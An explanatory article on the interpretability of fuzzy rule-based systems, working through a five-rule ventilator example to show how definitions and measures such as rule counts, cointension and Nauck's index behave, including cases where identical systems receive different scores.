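# Interpretability of fuzzy rule-based systems and the measures used to quantify it

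## What a fuzzy rule-based system is

A fuzzy rule-based system is a computer model that turns inputs into an output using IF-THEN rules written in ordinary words, such as "IF temperature is HIGH THEN ventilation is FULL". A word such as HIGH stands for a fuzzy set, which a value can belong to partly, so 24 degrees may count as mostly MEDIUM and a little HIGH. Engineers have built these systems since the 1970s, at first to control machines and later also to classify cases and predict quantities.

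In *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, Hüllermeier (2017) attributes much of the popularity of rule-based models to the idea that a person can potentially read the rules and understand what the system does, unlike with "black-box" models such as neural networks. He doubts that much of this comprehensibility remains when a program extracts the rules from data. This quality is usually called interpretability, which is roughly how easily a person can read and understand the model. In the 1990s some researchers began to argue that fuzzy systems are not automatically interpretable, and the field has since produced many measures of interpretability. These measures all apply to the same few parts of a system: fuzzy sets, words, rules, and a procedure for getting from the rules to an answer.

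### Fuzzy sets and the words attached to them

In ordinary set theory, an object either belongs to a set or does not. Lotfi Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets* (1965) defines a fuzzy set by its membership function, which gives every object a grade between 0 and 1. His first example is the class of numbers "much greater than 1", in which he gives 5 a grade of 0.01, 10 a grade of 0.2, 100 a grade of 0.95 and 500 a grade of 1. He calls such a characterization precise although subjective. Someone else might well choose a different membership function, but each one is exact, so a computer can work with it like any other function.

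A grade of membership is not a probability, because it reflects the vagueness of a phrase such as "much greater than 1" rather than uncertainty about the number. The number 10 is known exactly, and no experiment could show that it is "much greater than 1" one time in five. Zadeh later described a fuzzy set informally as "a class with unsharp boundaries", which is probably the most convenient short definition.

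A linguistic term is a word, such as LOW or HIGH, that names a fuzzy set on a variable. Zadeh developed the idea of a linguistic variable, which takes words as its values, during the 1970s, most fully in a long 1975 paper. The fuzzy sets on one variable make up its fuzzy partition. The partition is strong if the memberships add up to 1 at every value of the variable.

*Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, by Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, distinguishes two levels of a fuzzy system. The upper level contains the words and the rules. The lower level contains the membership functions and the arithmetic that stands in for "and" and "then", and it alone determines what the system computes. Alonso and colleagues point out that the assignment of words to fuzzy sets is arbitrary in principle, provided that the same word always goes with the same set. An engineer could swap the labels LOW and HIGH throughout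 a system without changing any output, but the rules would then mislead readers.

### A ventilator with five rules

Take a ventilator with three settings, OFF, HALF and FULL, and a controller that picks one of them from the temperature T, between 0 and 40 degrees, and the humidity H, between 0 and 100 per cent. Both variables have the terms LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH, and all the membership functions are triangles (at the two ends of the scale, half-triangles). For temperature they are:

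- LOW(T) = 1 − T/20 up to 20 degrees, and 0 above that
- MEDIUM(T) = 1 − |T − 20|/20
- HIGH(T) = T/20 − 1 from 20 degrees upwards, and 0 below that

For temperature, LOW peaks at 0 degrees, MEDIUM at 20 and HIGH at 40, and each triangle falls to zero where its neighbour peaks. Humidity follows the same pattern, with MEDIUM peaking at 50. Both partitions are strong, meaning that the memberships add up to 1 at every value. At 5 degrees, for instance, LOW is 0.75, MEDIUM is 0.25 and HIGH is 0.

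The rule base, the full list of rules, has five entries:

1. IF T is LOW THEN ventilation is OFF
2. IF T is MEDIUM AND H is LOW THEN ventilation is OFF
3. IF T is MEDIUM AND H is MEDIUM THEN ventilation is HALF
4. IF T is MEDIUM AND H is HIGH THEN ventilation is FULL
5. IF T is HIGH THEN ventilation is FULL

A clause such as "T is MEDIUM" is called a condition. Humidity appears only in the rules for medium temperature, because the ventilator stays off in a cold room and runs at full power in a hot room, whatever the humidity.

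Suppose the sensors read T = 24 and H = 70. The controller first looks up the memberships. A temperature of 24 is MEDIUM to degree 0.8 and HIGH to degree 0.2, and a humidity of 70 is MEDIUM to degree 0.6 and HIGH to degree 0.4. Neither reading is LOW to any degree.

Next the controller works out how far the input satisfies the IF part of each rule, which is the rule's firing strength. For a rule with two conditions this takes some arithmetic for "and", and there is more than one candidate. Zadeh defined the intersection of two fuzzy sets by taking the smaller of the two grades, and introduced the product of the grades as a separate operation. The product never exceeds the minimum. Both give the familiar "and" when every grade is 0 or 1, so ordinary logic offers no help in choosing between them. With the product, the strengths are these:

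| Rule | Working | Firing strength |
|---|---|---|
| T LOW gives OFF | 0 | 0 |
| T MEDIUM and H LOW gives OFF | 0.8 × 0 | 0 |
| T MEDIUM and H MEDIUM gives HALF | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| T MEDIUM and H HIGH gives FULL | 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.32 |
| T HIGH gives FULL | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The five strengths add up to 1, and they do so for every possible input. The three temperature grades sum to 1, and the humidity rules merely split the share of MEDIUM among themselves. (With the minimum the strengths would be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which sum to 1.2.)

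The last step is to choose a setting. Hüllermeier explains that when the THEN part of a rule is simply a class, evaluating the rule base usually means finding the best-supported rule for each class and choosing the class whose rule is strongest. Here that is HALF, at 0.48. He also mentions methods that combine the predictions of several rules. An obvious one adds up the strengths of the rules for each class. HALF then has 0.48 and FULL has 0.32 + 0.20 = 0.52, so the ventilator runs at full power. The rules alone do not show which method the system uses.

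### A word or a formula in the THEN part

Fuzzy rules entered engineering through work on a model steam engine. In the early 1970s, S. Assilian, a doctoral student at Queen Mary College in London, wanted a human operator to train a learning controller for the engine, but the training went badly. In his thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, he attributes the failure largely to the difficulty operators have in turning a strategy they can express in words into exact quantities. He therefore kept the strategy in words and represented each word with a fuzzy set. In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of their 1975 paper, Mamdani and Assilian (1999) report that the resulting control strategy worked far better than they had expected. According to the thesis, it performed about as well as the conventional digital controller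 Assilian had designed as a benchmark.

Every ten seconds the controller read the error in the engine's pressure, the error in its speed, and the rate at which each was changing, and adjusted the heat and the throttle. The errors were measured in steps from −6 to +6. In the fuzzy set "positive big", +3 had a membership of 0.1, +4 had 0.4, +5 had 0.8 and +6 had 1. One rule amounts to "if the pressure is far too high and is not already returning quickly to its target, then cut the heat by a large amount". "Large amount" is also a fuzzy set, on the scale of heat changes. Rules with a fuzzy set in the THEN part are now called Mamdani rules, after Assilian's co-author Ebrahim Mamdani.

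A heater cannot act on a fuzzy set, however, so the controller has to turn the word back into a number. In Assilian's scheme, the controller cuts off each rule's output set at the rule's firing strength, then combines the truncated sets by taking the highest value at each point. The last step, defuzzification, reduces the combined shape to one number. Assilian used the position of the highest peak, or the midpoint if there were two equal peaks or a plateau, and considered the choice of procedure to be up to the designer.

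In the ventilator example, the result depends on that choice. If a dial from 0 to 100 replaces the three settings, OFF, HALF and FULL can be triangular fuzzy sets that peak at 0, 50 and 100. For the same input, with the strengths in the table, truncation leaves HALF with a plateau at height 0.48 between 24 and 76 on the dial, and FULL with one at height 0.32. Assilian's procedure takes the middle of the higher plateau and sets the dial to 50. Another common procedure takes the centre of gravity of the whole shape and sets the dial to about 53. The rule for high temperature has no effect on either result, because the overlay keeps only the stronger of the two rules for FULL.

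Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, kept the fuzzy conditions but replaced the word in Mamdani and Assilian's THEN part with a linear formula. They also showed how to identify such a model from a system's recorded inputs and outputs, and tried the method on a water cleaning process and a converter in a steel plant. A Takagi-Sugeno rule for the ventilator might be "IF T is MEDIUM AND H is HIGH THEN ventilation = 20 + T + 0.5 × H". Each rule gives a number directly, and the system's output is the average of these numbers, weighted by the rules' firing strengths.

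In the simplest version every formula is a constant. Kober and Babuška (2018), in *Lecture 2*, give the output for a model with K rules as

y = (w₁b₁ + … + w_K b_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

where w is the firing strength of a rule and b its constant. With the constants 0, 50 and 100 for OFF, HALF and FULL, the ventilator's dial goes to 0.48 × 50 + 0.32 × 100 + 0.20 × 100 = 76. That is a long way from 50 or 53, for the same five rules and the same input, and this time both rules for FULL count. If the rule for medium temperature and high humidity uses the formula above instead of its constant, it delivers 20 + 24 + 35 = 79 rather than 100, and the dial drops to about 69.

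The version with constants is easy to follow, at least with triangular sets and a strong partition. At T = 20 and H = 50, only the rule for HALF fires, so the output is exactly 50. A reader can check any other pair of peaks in the same way. Between peaks, the system interpolates. With a single input, the output consists of straight line segments that join the constants.

Descriptions of Takagi-Sugeno systems disagree about how interpretable full formulas are. The textbook chapter *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems* treats Mamdani systems as a special case of Takagi-Sugeno systems and names one drawback of the latter, that they are less intuitive. IEEE's topic page *Takagi-Sugeno model* credits the approach with keeping the interpretability of fuzzy rules while allowing formal stability analysis. The textbook seems closer to the truth for anyone who wants an explanation in words, since no word corresponds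 to the 0.5 in front of H. A control engineer might still agree with IEEE, because each formula is a simple linear law for one region of operation, and control engineers are used to reading linear laws. Alonso and colleagues reserve the plain term "fuzzy system" for the Mamdani kind and its later extensions.

### Rules from an expert and rules from data

Assilian himself was the expert who supplied the steam engine's rules. He divided the engine's possible states into areas and wrote down what he would do in each, which gave him eleven rules for the heater and eleven for the throttle. On the first run the pressure climbed nicely to its target but then wandered around it. His software recorded which rules contributed to each action, and he used this record to trace the problem to three heater rules. The main cause was a rule that prescribed no action whenever the pressure was close to the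 target and hardly moving, regardless of direction, so a slow drift away from the target went uncorrected. Assilian rewrote the three rules, added four more for the region around the target, and deleted two throttle rules. Because the rules form an unordered list, he could make each change without rearranging the other rules.

Fuzzy rules were invented for situations in which the person who repairs the system also wrote it and knows what every line was supposed to do. Hüllermeier gives a later example from the textile industry, in which an expert describes the colour yield of dyed polyester with eight rules about dye concentration, temperature and time. To turn these rules into a working model, someone still has to do several things the rules don't cover: give each word a fuzzy set, choose the arithmetic for "and" and "then", pick an inference procedure such as Mamdani's or Takagi and Sugeno's,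 and decide how to convert numbers into fuzzy sets and back.

Sometimes it is unclear how the rules relate to each other. One of the dyeing rules gives a high yield for medium temperature and high concentration. Another gives a medium yield for the same temperature and concentration when the time is short, so both rules fire in that case. The expert presumably meant the second rule as an exception to the first, but the standard inference procedures don't handle exceptions and will blend the two.

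Writing rules by hand is slow, and tuning them is hard because the sets, the rules and the operators interact. Where measurements exist, a program can find the rules from the data. Given N recorded inputs x₁, …, x_N and outputs y₁, …, y_N, it searches for a rule base and membership functions whose computed output f(xₙ) is close to yₙ for every n. Common approaches include evolutionary algorithms, which combine and select candidate rule bases, and neuro-fuzzy systems, which combine fuzzy rules with neural networks. Hüllermeier observes that a fuzzy system built this way is another method of statistical regression. Some Takagi-Sugeno systems with bell-shaped membership functions are formally more or less equivalent to radial basis function networks, a type of neural network.

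Suppose a program fits fuzzy sets to a thousand records of temperature, humidity and the setting a caretaker chose by hand. If moving the peak of MEDIUM from 20 degrees to 27 reduced the error, the program would move it, and the printed rule would still read "IF T is MEDIUM". Hüllermeier objects that fitted sets are chosen primarily for accurate prediction, that they depend on a random sample and perhaps on a few outliers in it, and that there is no guarantee any sensible word describes them. He describes the human as having gone from the producer of the model to its consumer.

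Some systems combine expert knowledge with data. In the dyeing application, researchers took the rules from the expert and used data to calibrate the rules' numerical parameters. This can help a good deal when there are few measurements, because the expert's rules keep the program from fitting noise. But if some of the rules are wrong, they also keep it from finding the best model.

Alonso and colleagues divide the history of the field into three periods. Up to about 1990, researchers mostly encoded expert knowledge in a few simple variables and took interpretability for granted. In the 1990s they turned to learning from data, which improved accuracy but produced very complicated rules. After 2000 they tried to combine the two approaches and consider both accuracy and interpretability. The boundaries are rough, since Takagi and Sugeno were already identifying models from data in 1985, and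 *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990) lists their work on deriving control rules under 1983. But the order is right, and it explains why hardly anyone tried to measure interpretability in the first 25 years, because nobody had much reason to ask whether a person could understand the rules as long as experts wrote them.

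## What interpretability was taken to mean

Alonso and colleagues also charted the number of papers on the interpretability of fuzzy systems published each year from 1983 to 2012. There were only a few before 1990 and not many in the 1990s. The number grew exponentially from the end of the 1990s until 2009, then fell back to its 2003 level by 2012. Even at its peak the literature was small, since the chart's scale stops at 38 papers a year. The last drop may partly reflect papers that databases had not yet listed, but it still led Alonso and colleagues to urge their field to keep working on interpretability.

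Casillas, Cordón, Herrera and Magdalena edited two books in 2003. *Accuracy Improvements in Linguistic Fuzzy Modeling* covers ways to make an interpretable system more accurate, and *Interpretability Issues in Fuzzy Modeling* covers ways to make an accurate system more interpretable. In *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011) attribute the large number of papers published in 2003 to these two books, and see interest rising again from 2007.

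Learning from data also created a practical need for a numerical measure of interpretability. A program may compare thousands of candidate systems. It can calculate each one's error from the data, but people can't judge how well each one reads during the search. The program therefore needed a formula for interpretability, and researchers had to decide what interpretability was before they could write one.

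### Definitions

One definition came from machine learning, where Ryszard Michalski proposed a "comprehensibility postulate" in 1983. Michalski worked on programs that learn general descriptions from examples, and he wrote that their results should be symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same cases. Each component should be a single chunk of information that a person can put directly into natural language, and the description should connect quantities with qualities. Alonso and colleagues apply the postulate to fuzzy systems. A condition such as "T is MEDIUM" easily meets it, but the weights of a neural network do not. Alonso and colleagues conclude that neural networks fall short of the postulate unless someone processes the result further to make it interpretable.

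The comparison with an expert is awkward because an expert might never have written down a relation that is new to them, yet Alonso and colleagues value interpretable rules partly because an expert can check whether they express new and interesting relations in the data. Michalski's postulate leaves some room for such relations, since the expert looks at the same cases as the program and could have noticed them too. Under a strict reading, an unexpected rule would still count against the program, even if the rule were clear and true.

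Michalski also recognised that a program needs a way to choose among unlimited possible descriptions. According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), he named simplicity as the typical criterion and referred to earlier philosophical work on it. In one of those works, from 1960, Post warned against judging simplicity "solely on the linguistic form of the theory". The warning applies to the number of rules and the length of each rule, which are features of linguistic form. The minimum description length principle formalises the preference for simplicity. It adds the complexity of the model to the complexity of the data encoded with the model's help. Under this principle, a short rule base that fits badly has little advantage, because its many errors lengthen the encoding of the data.

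Zadeh contributed the concept of cointension. Two concepts are cointensive if they refer to almost the same things. In a fuzzy system that describes temperature, the word HIGH stands for a fuzzy set, but it also calls up a concept in the reader's mind, and the two should cover roughly the same temperatures. Alonso and colleagues consider this match the essence of interpretability and extend it from single words to rules and whole systems. On their account, a system is comprehensible only if the meaning of its sets and operators is cointensive with what a reader infers from the words.

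Suppose a program moves the peak of the ventilator's MEDIUM set from 20 degrees to 27, and stretches LOW and narrows HIGH so that the partition is still strong. A reader who thinks of 20 degrees as medium will expect the system to treat 24 degrees as slightly warm, but it now treats 24 degrees as slightly cool, with membership 0.89 in MEDIUM, 0.11 in LOW and 0 in HIGH. At 70 per cent humidity, adding up the rule strengths gives HALF 0.53 and FULL 0.36, so the ventilator runs at half power. With the original sets, the same method gave FULL. The rule base is no harder to read, but the reader's expectations of how the system behaves are now wrong.

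Gacto and colleagues define cointension differently, as how close a model's input-output relation is to that of the thing it models. This definition does not involve the reader at all, so an accurate neural network would be highly cointensive even though nobody could read it. Their version is much easier to calculate, but it is hard to distinguish from accuracy.

Nguyen and Alonso (2017), in *Looking for a real-world-semantics-based approach to the interpretability of fuzzy systems*, also wanted to include the outside world in the definition. They observe that earlier studies mainly analysed the relation between the model and a user, such as a domain expert or a designer. They instead start from what words mean in the real world and relate each component of the system, including the inference procedure, to a part of that world. This guards against errors that the model and the user share.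 For example, a caretaker and a ventilation system might define a humid room in the same way, and both definitions could be wrong about when a room needs air.

Bodenhofer and Bauer took a more mathematical approach in a chapter of *Interpretability Issues in Fuzzy Modeling*, where they defined interpretability axiomatically for a single linguistic variable. Alonso and colleagues describe this as the first formal definition of interpretability in the fuzzy literature. It requires the fuzzy sets to preserve the relations between the words they represent, most obviously their order, in which LOW comes before MEDIUM and MEDIUM before HIGH. If M(A) is the fuzzy set for the word A, then whenever A comes before B, M(A) must come before M(B).

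To apply this, a designer has to decide what "before" means for two overlapping curves, and comparing their peaks is not enough. Suppose LOW is a narrow triangle from 5 to 15 degrees with its peak at 10, and MEDIUM is a wide one with its peak at 20, falling to zero 30 degrees to either side. The peaks are in the right order, but at 5 degrees MEDIUM has a membership of 0.5 and LOW has none, so a cold room counts as medium and not at all low. A sensible ordering of fuzzy sets should rule this out. It would not rule out the shift of MEDIUM to 27 degrees, which leaves all three sets in order. Checking the axioms can therefore reveal words that are inconsistent with each other, but not a whole scale that differs from the reader's.

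### Readability and comprehensibility

Alonso and colleagues divide interpretability into readability and comprehensibility. Readability is how easily a person can take in the written description. It depends on the structure and size of the rule base, because people can hold only a few items in short-term memory. Comprehensibility, which includes cointension, is how well the reader understands what the system means and does.

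Readability and comprehensibility can change independently. Swapping the labels LOW and HIGH ruins the ventilator's comprehensibility but not its readability, since every sentence keeps the same length and form. Writing the ventilator out as nine rules, one for each pair of temperature and humidity terms, would give an engineer more to read without changing what any word means.

Alonso and colleagues also connect readability with the description as a whole and comprehensibility with individual inferences, or how the system gets from a particular input to its answer. The ventilator's five rules are very readable, but someone who has memorized them cannot always predict the setting without knowing how the controller combines them.

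Researchers elsewhere in AI have had a similar disagreement. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) contrasts Kotsiantis (2007), who called rule learners and decision trees naturally easy to interpret, with Lipton (2016), who argued that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. Lipton argued that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also suspected that "interpretability" refers to more than one concept, and he separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations produced afterwards. The definitions proposed for fuzzy systems all concern transparency, because the researchers who proposed them wanted people to be able to read the model itself.

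### Why one number is hard to find

Interpretability depends on the reader as well as the model, unlike error, which is the same for anyone who tests the model on the same data. Alonso and colleagues describe interpretability as a quality of the model, even though it refers to something the user does, and they consider any assessment of it extremely subjective because it depends on the assessor's knowledge and experience. For example, a caretaker in Helsinki and one in Seville may well disagree about whether 24 degrees is medium. The same fuzzy set would then match one caretaker's concept but not the other's, and an average rating across people from both cities would mostly reflect how many came from each.

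Even for a single reader, the desirable properties conflict. If a designer pulls two fuzzy sets apart to make them easier to distinguish, some values between them may no longer belong properly to either, which damages coverage. To combine such properties in one score, someone has to choose weights, and nothing in the systems being compared determines which weights are right. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for readability and 0.4 for comprehensibility, and system B scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, by 0.70 to 0.65. If readability counts for 70 per cent, A scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.66.

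The weights might depend on the purpose, and there are several purposes. Alonso and colleagues want people to be able to combine learned rules with their own knowledge, edit the rules, check them against common sense, and trust the system. Someone editing rules needs to know what changing one will do, while someone checking them mainly needs the words to be accurate. Alonso and colleagues regard trust as the most important reason for interpretable fuzzy models, and explain it as the ability to convince end users that a model is reliable. Optimising for this is risky, because a description can convince people without being accurate. Silva and colleagues cite a summary of research in which people preferred simpler explanations to more likely ones.

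Alonso and colleagues respond by asking for two kinds of index. Objective indices would allow fair comparisons between systems built for the same problem, while subjective ones would help adapt a system to a particular user. This seems reasonable, although it means abandoning the idea that one number could serve both purposes.

### Sorting the measures

In 2008 Zhou and Gan divided interpretability into a low level, which concerns the fuzzy sets, and a high level, which concerns the rules. This division follows the way engineers build a system, but it groups very different properties together. For example, the low level includes both the number of terms on the temperature scale and whether those terms are clearly different from each other. A designer could improve the number of terms by deleting one without learning whether the remaining terms are clearly different.

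Gacto and colleagues kept the distinction between fuzzy partitions and the rule base and crossed it with another, between structural measures (which they call complexity-based) and semantic ones. This gives four cells:

| | Rule base | Fuzzy partition |
|---|---|---|
| **Structural** | Number of rules; number of conditions | Number of membership functions; number of variables |
| **Semantic** | Consistency; rules firing at the same time; transparency of rule structure; cointension | Coverage; normalization; distinguishability; complementarity; relative measures |

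Among the semantic entries, consistency means that rules with similar IF parts have similar THEN parts. The number of rules firing at once matters because a reader has to combine all of them to understand one output. Normalization requires every fuzzy set to have at least one value that belongs to it fully, and complementarity requires the memberships at each value to add up to about 1, as they do in a strong partition. Relative measures compare the current fuzzy sets with earlier ones that a user defined or accepted, so they would detect the move of MEDIUM from 20 degrees to 27.

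The structural row roughly corresponds to readability and the semantic row to comprehensibility. Alonso and colleagues, who adopt the four groups, add that the structural indices are objective and the semantic ones inherently subjective. This is only partly true of the measures in the table, because a program can check semantic measures such as coverage, complementarity and the number of rules that fire together. Among the semantic measures, cointension in Zadeh's sense most clearly needs a reader, and relative measures need one at the start to approve the original sets.

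Gacto and colleagues classified the literature up to about 2010 and found that most papers used structural measures. The number of rules was among the most common, although they consider the total number of conditions more complete because it reflects both the number and length of the rules. For partitions, most papers set a maximum number of membership functions. Gacto and colleagues point out that reducing the number of variables may help more in problems with many variables.

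Gacto and colleagues found the fewest measures in the semantic cell for rule bases, though they called those few promising. The semantic cell for partitions contains more work, but much of it imposes constraints, which a system either meets or violates. Only nine of the 45 entries in their table include a measure, which a program can use to determine that one partition is somewhat better than another, and only one of those nine is relative. Gacto and colleagues expected accepted semantic measures to emerge through use, as had happened with the number of rules. But researchers may also have adopted the number of rules because it is easy to count, and its popularity is not evidence that it tracks what readers understand. A few years later, Alonso and colleagues still found only a few indices that dealt with meaning and no universal index.

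### Explainable systems and medical applications

More recent literature has moved towards explanation. *Explainable Fuzzy Systems* (Alonso, Castiello and colleagues, 2021) covers the design of interpretable fuzzy systems and tools that generate visualizations and natural-language descriptions of a system's output. With these tools, the rules are no longer the only text that the user reads. A generated paragraph about why the ventilator is at full power can be clear when the rules are not, or the reverse, and a measure of the rule base would not detect a bad paragraph.

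Medicine is one of the fields where researchers most often give interpretability as a reason to use fuzzy methods. *Evolution of fuzzy logic in medical applications* (Salvi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) reviews healthcare studies from 2017 to 2025. It covers 88 papers (91 according to the abstract), selected from 657 search results by removing duplicates, irrelevant work and weak studies. In the body of the review, 18 per cent of the studies use traditional fuzzy systems, 55 per cent combine fuzzy methods with other machine learning, and 27 per cent add them to deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. The abstract gives about 30, 34 and 33 per cent, so these proportions are best taken as rough. The trend towards deep learning is clearer, since it accounts for almost half of the papers published from 2023 to 2025.

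Salvi and colleagues repeatedly credit fuzzy methods with interpretability, but they did not assess it. They scored each paper from 0 to 3 on methodological rigour, validation, clinical relevance and technical innovation, and excluded papers with fewer than 9 points. A paper could have received all 12 points even if its system's rules were unreadable. For individual studies, they mostly list accuracy and, for image segmentation, measures of overlap with the correct region. Average accuracy was 92.3 per cent for traditional fuzzy systems, 95.2 per cent for combinations with machine learning and 95.9 per cent for combinations with deep learning, with no statistically significant differences. They give no corresponding figures for how well anyone understood the systems.

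Many of these systems have no rules to read. Several of the "traditional fuzzy systems" use fuzzy c-means, which groups similar data points, such as the pixels of a brain scan, and lets each point belong partly to several groups. Another combines fuzzy sets with a convolutional neural network, a type of network often used for images. Such methods may handle blurred boundaries well, but using degrees of membership does not by itself make them interpretable in the way IF-THEN rules are.

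*Fuzzy Theory in Healthcare*, a survey of more than 147 studies, found that most medical models still relied on rules designed by experts rather than on tuning from data. Salvi and colleagues' figures differ, probably in large part because the two reviews included different papers. According to the survey, these models adapt poorly as medical knowledge changes, and many had no clinical validation. Salvi and colleagues also found little clinical validation. Over 90 per cent of the papers they reviewed tested systems only on existing benchmark data, and fewer than 5 per cent reported testing at several centres or on new patients in a clinic.

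## Counting rules, conditions and terms

The structural measures start from four counts that a program can find without running the system: rules, conditions, variables, and terms per variable. The ventilator has five rules, two variables and three terms per variable. It has eight conditions, because the rules for low and high temperature have one each and the three rules for medium temperature have two each.

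Total rule length is the number of conditions summed over all rules, and Alonso and colleagues credit the name to Ishibuchi and his co-workers. In one place they count only the conditions, but in another they also include the clause in the THEN part. The ventilator's total is 8 by the first count and 13 by the second.

Counting only conditions, or counting the THEN parts too, can change how two rule bases compare. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, count only conditions, so a hundred rules with one condition each get the same total as a single rule with a hundred conditions, which they concede is debatable. If the THEN parts count too, the totals are 200 and 101. It isn't obvious which rule base is better. A hundred short rules are a lot to read, but each makes sense by itself. A fuzzy rule with a hundred conditions would hardly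 ever have any effect. If "and" is computed as a product, an input that satisfies each condition to degree 0.9 gives the rule a firing strength of only about 0.00003.

### Seven, plus or minus two

Fuzzy researchers often judge whether a count is too high by the psychologist George Miller's famous 1956 estimate that people can hold "seven, plus or minus two" items in short-term memory. Alonso and colleagues also tie the readability of a rule base to short-term memory. They cite psychological studies for a limit of nine terms per variable, so that users can easily remember them, and recommend three to five.

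The argument from memory limits works better for terms than for rules. A reader who comes across MEDIUM in a rule needs to know where it lies on the scale and which terms are next to it, so it helps to have the whole scale in mind. Rules stay on the page, where the reader can look back at them, just as people can follow a twelve-step recipe by rereading it. We therefore can't infer how long a document people can understand from a limit on what they can hold in their heads.

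It is also unclear what should count as one item. The ventilator has five rules, eight conditions and six fuzzy sets, but a caretaker might remember it as three facts: it stays off in the cold, runs at full power in the heat, and follows the humidity in between. Likewise, nine terms in a natural order are probably easier to remember than nine unrelated words. Miller's number therefore supports a rule of thumb for the number of terms on a scale, but it doesn't give a maximum number of rules. Showing that people understand seven rules better than twelve would require experiments in which people read the rules.

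### How rules multiply with variables

A rule base can easily grow beyond any such limit if every combination of terms gets its own rule. With d variables and k terms on each, the designer has k choices for the first condition, k for the second, and so on, which makes k × k × … × k = k^d rules. Each rule has d conditions, so the total rule length is d × k^d. For three terms per variable:

| Variables | Rules | Conditions |
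|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 4 | 81 | 324 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,215 |

Each additional variable multiplies the number of rules by k, the number of terms per variable. Adding terms also increases the number of rules, which rises from 243 to 3,125 when five variables go from three terms each to five.

Leaving conditions out of rules avoids this growth. Ojha, Abraham and Snášel (2019), in *Heuristic Design of Fuzzy Inference Systems*, call a rule complete if its IF part uses every available input, and incomplete otherwise. With d inputs and k terms on each, an incomplete rule with j conditions replaces k^(d−j) complete ones. The ventilator's rule for low temperature covers three of the nine combinations of temperature and humidity, the rule for high temperature covers another three, and the three rules for medium temperature cover one each, so five rules cover the whole grid. The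 reduction can be much larger in bigger systems. With ten variables and three terms on each, a rule with two conditions covers 6,561 of the 59,049 combinations.

### Nauck's index

The four counts can point in different directions, so several researchers have combined them into one figure. Nauck (2003), in *Measuring interpretability in rule-based classification systems*, proposed an index for fuzzy rule bases that sort cases into classes, and added that it could describe any rule-based system that uses sets to partition its variables. Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Indices for Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, restate it as a product of three factors:

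index = comp × cov × part

- Complexity, comp, is the number of classes divided by the total number of conditions.
- Coverage, cov, measures how close the memberships on each variable come to adding up to 1, averaged over the variables.
- The partition factor, part, is the average of 1/(p − 1) over the variables, where p is the number of terms on a variable.

The number of classes is in the numerator of comp because a problem with more classes needs more rules. If every class has exactly one rule with one condition, comp is 1.

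Coverage takes a little more work. At each value of a variable, add up the memberships in all its fuzzy sets and call the sum h. If h is below 1, the value scores h. If h is above 1, it scores (p − h)/(p − 1). The variable's coverage is the average score over its whole range. On a scale with three terms, a sum of 0.8 scores 0.8, and so does a sum of 1.4, because (3 − 1.4)/2 = 0.8. Gaps and excessive overlap therefore both lower the index. (Taken literally, the formula in Razak and colleagues' paper gives a value with no membership at all a score of 1.5 on such a scale. This must be a slip, and the score should be 0.)

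For the ventilator, comp is 3/8, because there are three settings and eight conditions. Coverage is 1, because both partitions are strong. The partition factor is 1/2, because both variables have three terms. The index is

3/8 × 1 × 1/2 = 0.1875

on a scale where values near 1 mean high interpretability and values near 0 mean low interpretability.

A score of 0.1875 is difficult to judge because the index can reach 1 only if every variable has just two terms. Razak and colleagues give a standard textbook example with three rules: poor service earns a cheap tip, good service an average one, and excellent service a generous one. It is hard to imagine a more readable rule base, but its index is 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, the highest possible score with three terms per variable. The ventilator would also score 0.5 if its designer removed the humidity sensor and kept three rules, one for each temperature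 term. The rules would be easier to read, but the ventilator would treat dry and humid rooms alike.

Nauck's formula has no explicit weights, but multiplying the factors fixes how much each one matters. The resulting index is most sensitive to the number of terms in the range where that number probably matters least to a reader. Going from three terms to five on every variable changes the partition factor from 1/2 to 1/4, which lowers the index as much as doubling the number of conditions would, yet Alonso and colleagues consider anything from three to five terms convenient. Going from nine terms to ten, where the argument from memory would place the limit, only changes the factor from 1/8 to 1/9.

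Another difficulty is that a designer can raise the index by adding output terms when the output is a scale instead of a set of classes, because Razak and colleagues then put the number of output terms in the numerator of comp. In a classification problem, the task usually determines the number of classes. One of their examples contains two small systems that each have nine rules, 18 conditions and three terms per input. One scores 0.083 and the other 0.194, because the second has more output terms (seven, to judge by the arithmetic). If the ventilator's rule for medium temperature and high humidity prescribed a new setting called STRONG instead of FULL, the index would rise from 0.1875 to 4/8 × 1/2 = 0.25, although readers would have one more word to learn.

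### Five rules or nine

The ventilator's rules for low and high temperature don't mention humidity. A program that writes only complete rules would replace "IF T is LOW THEN ventilation is OFF" with three rules, one each for low, medium and high humidity, all of which give OFF. It would split the rule for high temperature the same way, resulting in a full grid of nine rules and 18 conditions.

With the product for "and", and with the strengths of the rules for each setting added up, the two versions compute exactly the same function. The three new rules for low temperature have a combined strength of

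LOW(T) × LOW(H) + LOW(T) × MEDIUM(H) + LOW(T) × HIGH(H) = LOW(T) × (LOW(H) + MEDIUM(H) + HIGH(H)) = LOW(T)

because the memberships of humidity always add up to 1. This is the strength of the single rule they replaced, and the same holds for high temperature. At 24 degrees and 70 per cent humidity, for instance, the old rule for high temperature contributed 0.20 to FULL. The new ones contribute 0, 0.12 and 0.08. FULL still gets 0.52 and HALF still gets 0.48, so the ventilator runs at full power as before.

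Nauck's index, however, falls from 0.1875 to 3/18 × 1 × 1/2 = 0.083. The two ventilators behave identically, but one scores less than half as much as the other. This is possible because the index measures a description of the function, and the same function can have many descriptions.

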